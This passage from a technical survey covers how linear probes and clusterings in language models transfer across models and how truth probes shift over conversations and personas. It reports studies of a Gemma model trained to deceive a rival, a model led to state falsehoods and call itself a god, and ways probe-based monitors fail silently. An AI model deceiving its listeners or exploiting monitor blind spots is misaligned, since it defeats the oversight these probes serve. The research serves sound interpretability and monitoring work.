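The average difference is 2/3, so the score is 1/3. If $Q$ instead assigns "Swedish" only 60% to the cluster with "Danish" and 40% to the cluster with "Sweden", its similarities become 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The average difference falls to 0.4, and the score rises to 0.6.

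Unrelated clusterings would not generally score 0, and unassigned tokens can inflate the score. In the simplest case, an unassigned token has no membership in any cluster, so two such tokens have identical lists and the formula counts them as a perfect pair. Specht and colleagues' method typically left about 55% of tokens unassigned. Two unrelated clusterings that each did this, and divided the other tokens among many small clusters, would score about 0.63. If both left out the same tokens, they would score close to 1 even if their clusters had nothing in common. A high score can therefore partly reflect agreement about which tokens are hard to group.

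Specht and colleagues used the score to compare the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 models across stages of post-training. The series starts from Llama-3.1-8B and continues with supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The largest shift was between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version. The last two versions were the most similar, scoring 0.85 to 0.86 in most layers. Every comparison scored above 0.8, against a rough chance level of 0.63, so post-training seems to have kept most of the grouping.

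In most comparisons, similarity dropped between layers 14 and 15 and did not begin to recover until about layer 22. The drop was especially common in comparisons with the base model. Part of the change at layer 15 was hard to interpret. When the researchers matched individual clusters from before and after preference training, one of the best matches at that layer paired "name beginnings" with "equality symbols".

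Laubrock also found most of the change during supervised fine-tuning, when OLMo 2's and Apertus's answers about textbooks got worse. The answers barely changed afterwards. One reason may be that supervised fine-tuning alters more of the model than later stages do. Specht and colleagues cite a study of the Tulu-3 models in which preference training left about 81% of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed most of them.

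The score between separate models depended strongly on whether they belonged to the same family. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters matched each other well, and layers at a similar relative depth matched best. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B matched much less well, although their middle layers still corresponded somewhat.

### Moving probes to another model

AlphaZero's second training run gave accuracy plots similar to the first, but with new probes trained on the new network. Using a probe from one model on another without new labels is harder. The probe's weights may not fit, because the models can have different numbers of coordinates. Even if the numbers match, coordinate 5 in one model has no particular relation to coordinate 5 in the other.

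Lee and Kondor propose comparing only the part of activation space that a set of probes can see. Put the weights of $k$ linear probes in the rows of a matrix $W$. If a vector $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h+v) = Wh,$$

so adding $v$ to an activation changes none of the scores. The probes can't distinguish activations that differ only by such a vector, and Lee and Kondor treat them as the same point. The space that remains has at most $k$ dimensions, even if the activations have thousands. They call it the probe-visible quotient.

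Now suppose that probes in another model can produce exactly the same set of scores as those in the first, including all their weighted sums. Let $h_1(x)$ and $h_2(x)$ be the two models' activations for input $x$, and let the $k$ probes in each model be independent of one another. There is then an invertible $k \times k$ matrix $M$ such that

$$W_2h_2(x) = M\,W_1h_1(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

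The visible parts match exactly up to this change of coordinates, whatever else the models represent. Real models meet the condition only approximately, so Lee and Kondor estimate the match from data. They trained 11 probes with labelled texts in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They then ran unlabelled texts through Qwen and a second model and fitted a linear map between the two sets of activations. With this map, the Qwen probes could score the second model's activations without any labels from that model. The AUROCs for five main concepts were:

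| Concept | Within Qwen-7B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Moved to a network with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The low scores for the random network show that most of the success depends on what Mistral has learned. For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes did at least as well as probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the second model. Using the transferred probes to choose the best of eight Mistral responses cut the share of harmful requests that Mistral complied with from 73.8% to 58.4%.

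These results don't mean that Qwen and Mistral use corresponding directions for everything. The unlabelled texts give the map a lot of information because the Qwen probes in effect provide approximate labels for them. Jailbreaking also transferred badly even though one of the 11 probes was for that concept, so including a concept does not guarantee that its probe will transfer.

### Concepts outside the visible part

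A small set of probes covers only a small part of activation space, and a new concept may lie mostly outside that part. Lee and Kondor measured this by calculating what fraction of a new concept's direction lies in the part the probes cover. They built a set of eight probes and held out three other concepts. For comparison, they fitted a map between the full activations of the two models.

| Held-out concept | Fraction visible | Mistral, visible part only | Mistral, full activations |
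|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.020 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Harmful content overall | 0.124 | 0.719 | 0.768 |

Restricting the comparison to the visible part made the transfer worse for all three concepts. Lee and Kondor see this as an advantage, because the low visible fraction shows in advance that the probes don't cover the concept. In a larger test, they call a transfer a "silent failure" if less than 5% of the concept's direction was visible but the full map still reached an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three target models. This happened for 24% of 21 concepts with the set of 11 probes, and for 38% with only five.

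The name is misleading, since these transfers worked fairly well but nothing measured without labels indicated that they would. The fraction is useful as a warning, but relying on it would have meant rejecting a probe for privacy violations that had an AUROC of 0.929 in Mistral. It would have given no warning for jailbreaking, which was in the set of 11. A small labelled test in the new model would have caught both mistakes.

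### Why probes can transfer when clusters don't match

The successful transfers from Qwen to Mistral and the weak cluster match between Qwen and Llama could both hold even for the same two models and the same texts. Some of the difference between the results could also come from the set-ups, because the studies used different models, and one clustered single tokens from Wikipedia while the other mostly tested detectors for harmful text.

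Two hypothetical models could represent the four earlier openings, about keys, a key, judges and a judge, by topic and number. The topic coordinate is ±5 in model A and ±1 in model B, while the number coordinate is ±1 in A and ±5 in B. Dividing A's topic coordinate by 5 and multiplying its number coordinate by 5 turns every activation in A into the corresponding one in B, so any linear probe for one model can be rescaled to give the same outputs on the other. Clustering into two groups, however, separates the openings by topic in A and by number in B. The two clusterings disagree on four of the six pairs of openings, and the alignment score is only 1/3.

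Even two models with identical outputs could differ in this way, because the argument behind the polynomial theorem allows any invertible linear map between their final activations. A fitted linear map can undo this difference, but the alignment score does not adjust for it. The transferred probes also needed the models to match in at most 11 dimensions, while the alignment score depends on everything that separates tokens in the full space. A weak cluster match therefore gives little reason to expect a particular probe to fail in another model, and successful transfer is only weak evidence that the two models organize their activations in the same way.

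## Stability across contexts and conversations

A model's activations for a question can change even though its weights stay fixed, because attention carries information forward from earlier in the context. A probe that works on questions asked alone may therefore fail late in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Over some conversations, their probe for factual answers began to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

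### The margin score

The researchers used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by telling the two words apart. The researchers inserted each possible answer as Gemma's reply and took the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They fitted a logistic regression probe on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual, and kept the rest for testing. A separate set covered the topic of a particular conversation, with questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

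Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a^+$ the factual answer and $a^-$ the other one. The margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+) - \phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big].$$

It is positive when the probe tends to score factual answers higher, and negative when it tends to score them lower. In this example, the scores are invented, and the researchers labeled "no" as the factual answer to both questions.

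| Question | "No" / "Yes", asked alone | Difference | "No" / "Yes", after a conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through the vacuum of space? | 3 / −2 | 5 | 2 / −2 | 4 |
| Do you experience qualia? | 2 / −1 | 3 | −5 / −1 | −4 |

The total margin falls from 8 to 0 because the probe still works on the first question but has reversed on the second. A probe that had stopped working could also give a total of 0, so it makes sense to report generic and topical questions separately, as Lampinen and colleagues did. The margin also hides any shift common to both answers. After the conversation, both answers about qualia score below zero, so a detector with its threshold at zero would classify both as non-factual.

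### Opposite day

In the first test, the user tells Gemma that today is opposite day and to give the opposite of the real answer to every question. The script then adds two examples, one of which has Gemma answering that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin for held-out science questions shrank after the instruction and turned negative after the examples. A probe for ethical answers also flipped, and a second model, Qwen3 14B, showed the same pattern with more noise. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

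This is poor evidence that Gemma came to represent the Earth as larger than the sun. In the training questions, the factual answer was also the answer the model was expected to give, so the probe could have learned to track either one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions, still labelled by the real facts, and refitted the probe.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how much this kind of refitting can matter. In the paper's game, a model is meant to tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the prescribed answer, because the two always agree. With rivals they always differ, so the probe's AUROC for one label is 1 minus its AUROC for the other. In a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals every time, such a probe scored 0.006 for the truth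 at the last layer, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth. It also had about twice as many training examples, so the result shows that the truth was still decodable, but not how much of the gain came from mixing the contexts.

Truth in this game is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the listener's role, so a linear probe that detects truth must use information beyond those two features. Likewise, if a linear probe on Gemma rates factual answers higher both with and without the opposite-day instruction, it can't be using only the expected answer.

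### Two replayed conversations

Lampinen and colleagues then used the refitted probe on two conversations. One, from an earlier publication, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both scripts as if Gemma had written them, though it had not, and tested the questions at several points.

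In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed positive, while the margin for questions on the topic turned negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No context | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
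| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because people disagree about the right answers to some questions about machine consciousness. The sets of topical questions may be small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras. The researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on generic questions in these same conversations, which favours stability on those questions. But the contrast between generic and topical questions appeared at every layer where the probe worked reliably, so the choice of layer doesn't explain it.

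Several variations help to show what matters:

- Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness, and the topical answers flipped in much the same way.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker.
- At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier replies. The topical margin partly recovered but did not become positive. The generic margin unexpectedly shrank, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.
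- A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the margin. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed it more, but much less than the conversations did.
- The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also flipped, somewhat less strongly, while the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

The effect of steering can depend on the context too. In a separate experiment, the researchers found a direction at the token before the answer that predicted whether "yes" was correct. Adding it made Gemma more likely to say "yes" to questions about chakras without any context, but more likely to say "no" after the chakra conversation. For questions about consciousness, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. The factuality probe uses activations at the answer itself, so this experiment doesn't show that the probe's direction influences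 Gemma's answers.

### Moved directions and moved items

A negative margin can occur because the direction that separates factual from non-factual answers has moved, or because the direction is the same but some answers have crossed to the other side.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the probe's weights are (1, 0), and the factual answer to every question initially differs from the non-factual one by (4, 0). Each question then contributes 4 to the margin. If the direction itself reverses, the difference becomes (−4, 0) for every question, so the probe fails on the question about sound in space as well as those about chakras. If only the answers about chakras switch sides, their difference becomes (−4, 0), while the difference for sound in space stays at (4, 0). The answers to Lampinen and colleagues' generic questions stayed separated, which favours the second explanation, in which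 items move along a fixed direction.

This doesn't settle the matter, because Gemma might have a separate direction for claims about chakras, which could have moved. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that models have truth directions ranging from very general to specific to one domain. One could test this by fitting a new probe on generic questions within the conversation. If its direction matched the old one and it also reversed on chakras, that would strengthen the case that the chakra claims moved rather than the direction.

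*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even irrelevant context noticeably shifts a sentence's position along a probe's direction. It also reports that moving a premise along that direction moves related conclusions.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that a short instruction can change the truth direction a probe finds. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with and without the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions fitted in the two settings were almost perpendicular at some layers. When the question was added, the probe fitted without it lost much of its accuracy on simple facts only at particular layers, but its accuracy fell consistently when the model had to count how many cities in a list were in a given country.

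Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the vector from a statement's false completion to its true one, with and without relevant context. In Llama's last layer, context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned this vector 13° to 22° further than random text did. Each vector comes from a single statement, so a large angle could mean either that the direction shared across statements turned or that only this statement's vector did.

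Refitting a probe for each context can also make a model's representation appear to change when it hasn't. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared 14 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for one Llama model. Probes refitted for each prompt on conversations with allies had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 when tested on conversations with rivals. A single probe, fitted on another prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had been perfect on allies. The refitted probe's score alone might have led someone to conclude that this prompt reversed the model's representation of truth.

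### Three explanations of the flips

The flips in conversation could mean that Gemma is playing a role, that what it represents as true has changed, or that the probe tracked expected answers all along. Each makes different predictions:

| Test | Playing a role | Changed beliefs | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sides argue | margin follows the speaker | margin does not switch with every speaker | margin follows the speaker's answers |
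| The role ends | margin recovers | change persists | margin follows the new answers |
| Opposite day begins after the chakra conversation | chakra margin stays negative | chakra margin stays negative | chakra margin turns positive, generic margin turns negative |

The argument between two copies of the model is evidence against a lasting change of belief, and Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. The incomplete recovery after the model criticized itself is harder to explain as role-play, though a single exchange may not be enough to end a role.

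A good explanation for the first probe's flip on opposite day is that it tracks expected answers. The refitted probe must track something else as well, but it was trained to handle only one way that truth and expected answers can differ, and they may differ in other ways in another conversation. The last test in the table would help because it would reverse the expected answers without giving the character new opinions. Lampinen and colleagues don't report such a test.

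### Probing a model in character

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing a role is enough to change a truth probe's output from false to true, so that a model playing Charles Darwin would represent Victorian errors as true. The tests used 15 personas, ten historical figures and five typical people of a period, and were run mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They compared false statements the persona would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light, with false statements the persona would have rejected.

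A system prompt alone made the model identify as the persona every time. But at layer 30, the prompt lowered the truth probe's scores even for the persona's own false beliefs, by 0.91, compared with 1.88 for falsehoods the persona would have rejected.

Fine-tuning on 300 in-character replies also had little effect. On a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1, it raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by 0.05. When challenged, the fine-tuned models defended those beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the persona would also have accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting, examples in the context and ordinary fine-tuning change what a model says much more than what it represents as true. More intensive character training had a larger effect, and training on bad medical advice, which makes models broadly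 misaligned, had the largest effect on the truth probe.

To separate moved directions from moved items, the researchers crossed two models with two probes for a larger set of 30 personas, which added fictional and contemporary figures. The average scores were:

| | Probe from the neutral model | Probe refitted to the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

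Each column uses the same probe throughout, so the fall of 0.351 in the first column comes from a change in the activations. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 (14° apart), and for Darwin the probes ranked the statements almost identically. The direction had therefore barely changed at this layer, though at a later layer the cosine similarity for the 15 main personas was 0.82. The researchers computed the averages in the table without the persona's system prompt, so they show the effect of fine-tuning, not of the model being in character.

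These results seem to conflict with the flips in Gemma, possibly because the set-ups differ. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues tested answers in the model's own reply. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested replies, from models playing personas, including Gemma 3 27B. Their new probe, trained partly on instructions to give false answers, had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.900 on Gemma, even when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

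The flips therefore seem unlikely to come simply from using Gemma or from testing the model's own replies. The remaining possible causes include the longer conversations and the probes' training data. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so running their probe on the chakra conversation would be useful.

### Unfamiliar statements counted as true

Another way to test stability is to change which statements count as true. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) did this with 21 models. They used fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and statements about invented places, drugs and words. They refitted probes with some of these statements labelled as true, then measured the share of real truths that the probes stopped classifying as true.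 The median was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions.

In a second test, they put 100 of the same statements in the prompt and asked the models about real facts. The models stopped calling many statements true that they had accepted before:

| Statements in the prompt | Cities: truths lost | Word definitions: truths lost |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns like real names and words | 51% | 49% |
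| Invented, with spelling patterns like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar statements were more disruptive than familiar fiction. The probe test changed only the labels and left the model's activations for each statement exactly the same, while the prompt test changed the context but measured only the model's answers. The gap between probes and answers therefore doesn't show that the model's internal representation of truth withstands such a context. Running the original probe on activations from the prompt test would check whether it does. The answers also included "neither true nor false", which may be a reasonable choice for an obscure town after 100 statements about towns that don't exist.

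### Checking a probe in its context of use

Anyone who plans to use a probe in conversations should fit it on varied contexts, including some where the right answer differs from the expected one. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes often transferred poorly between domains, but that training on all the domains together restored strong performance. Such training requires labelled examples of false or deceptive answers, which may not exist for a new model.

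Training a probe on varied contexts doesn't guarantee that it will work in new ones either. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on opposite-day prompts, but its classifications still flipped in a conversation about chakras. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes fitted on both allies and rivals were perfect when the prompt stated the secret bit, but their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer it.

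Generic control questions help locate a failure. If they fail along with the topical questions, the probe probably doesn't suit the context. This happened with contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a truth direction without labels. Lampinen and colleagues kept 70 of 100 directions that were at least 90% accurate on generic questions asked alone, but after a conversation many of the 70 did worse than chance on generic questions too. If only the topical questions fail, their position along the direction has probably changed. Generic questions are not enough on their own, because a monitor that checked only general facts would have found little wrong in the chakra conversation.

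The most direct check of a probe's stability is to insert labelled questions on the topic at several points in copies of real conversations, using a separate copy for each question so that one doesn't influence the next. Comparing the original probe with a refitted one is also useful, as is looking at the scores for both answers as well as the margin between them. Steering vectors need the same check, since one that pushes towards "yes" at the start of a conversation may push towards "no" later. The test is imperfect because a sudden factual question can itself change the role the model is playing.
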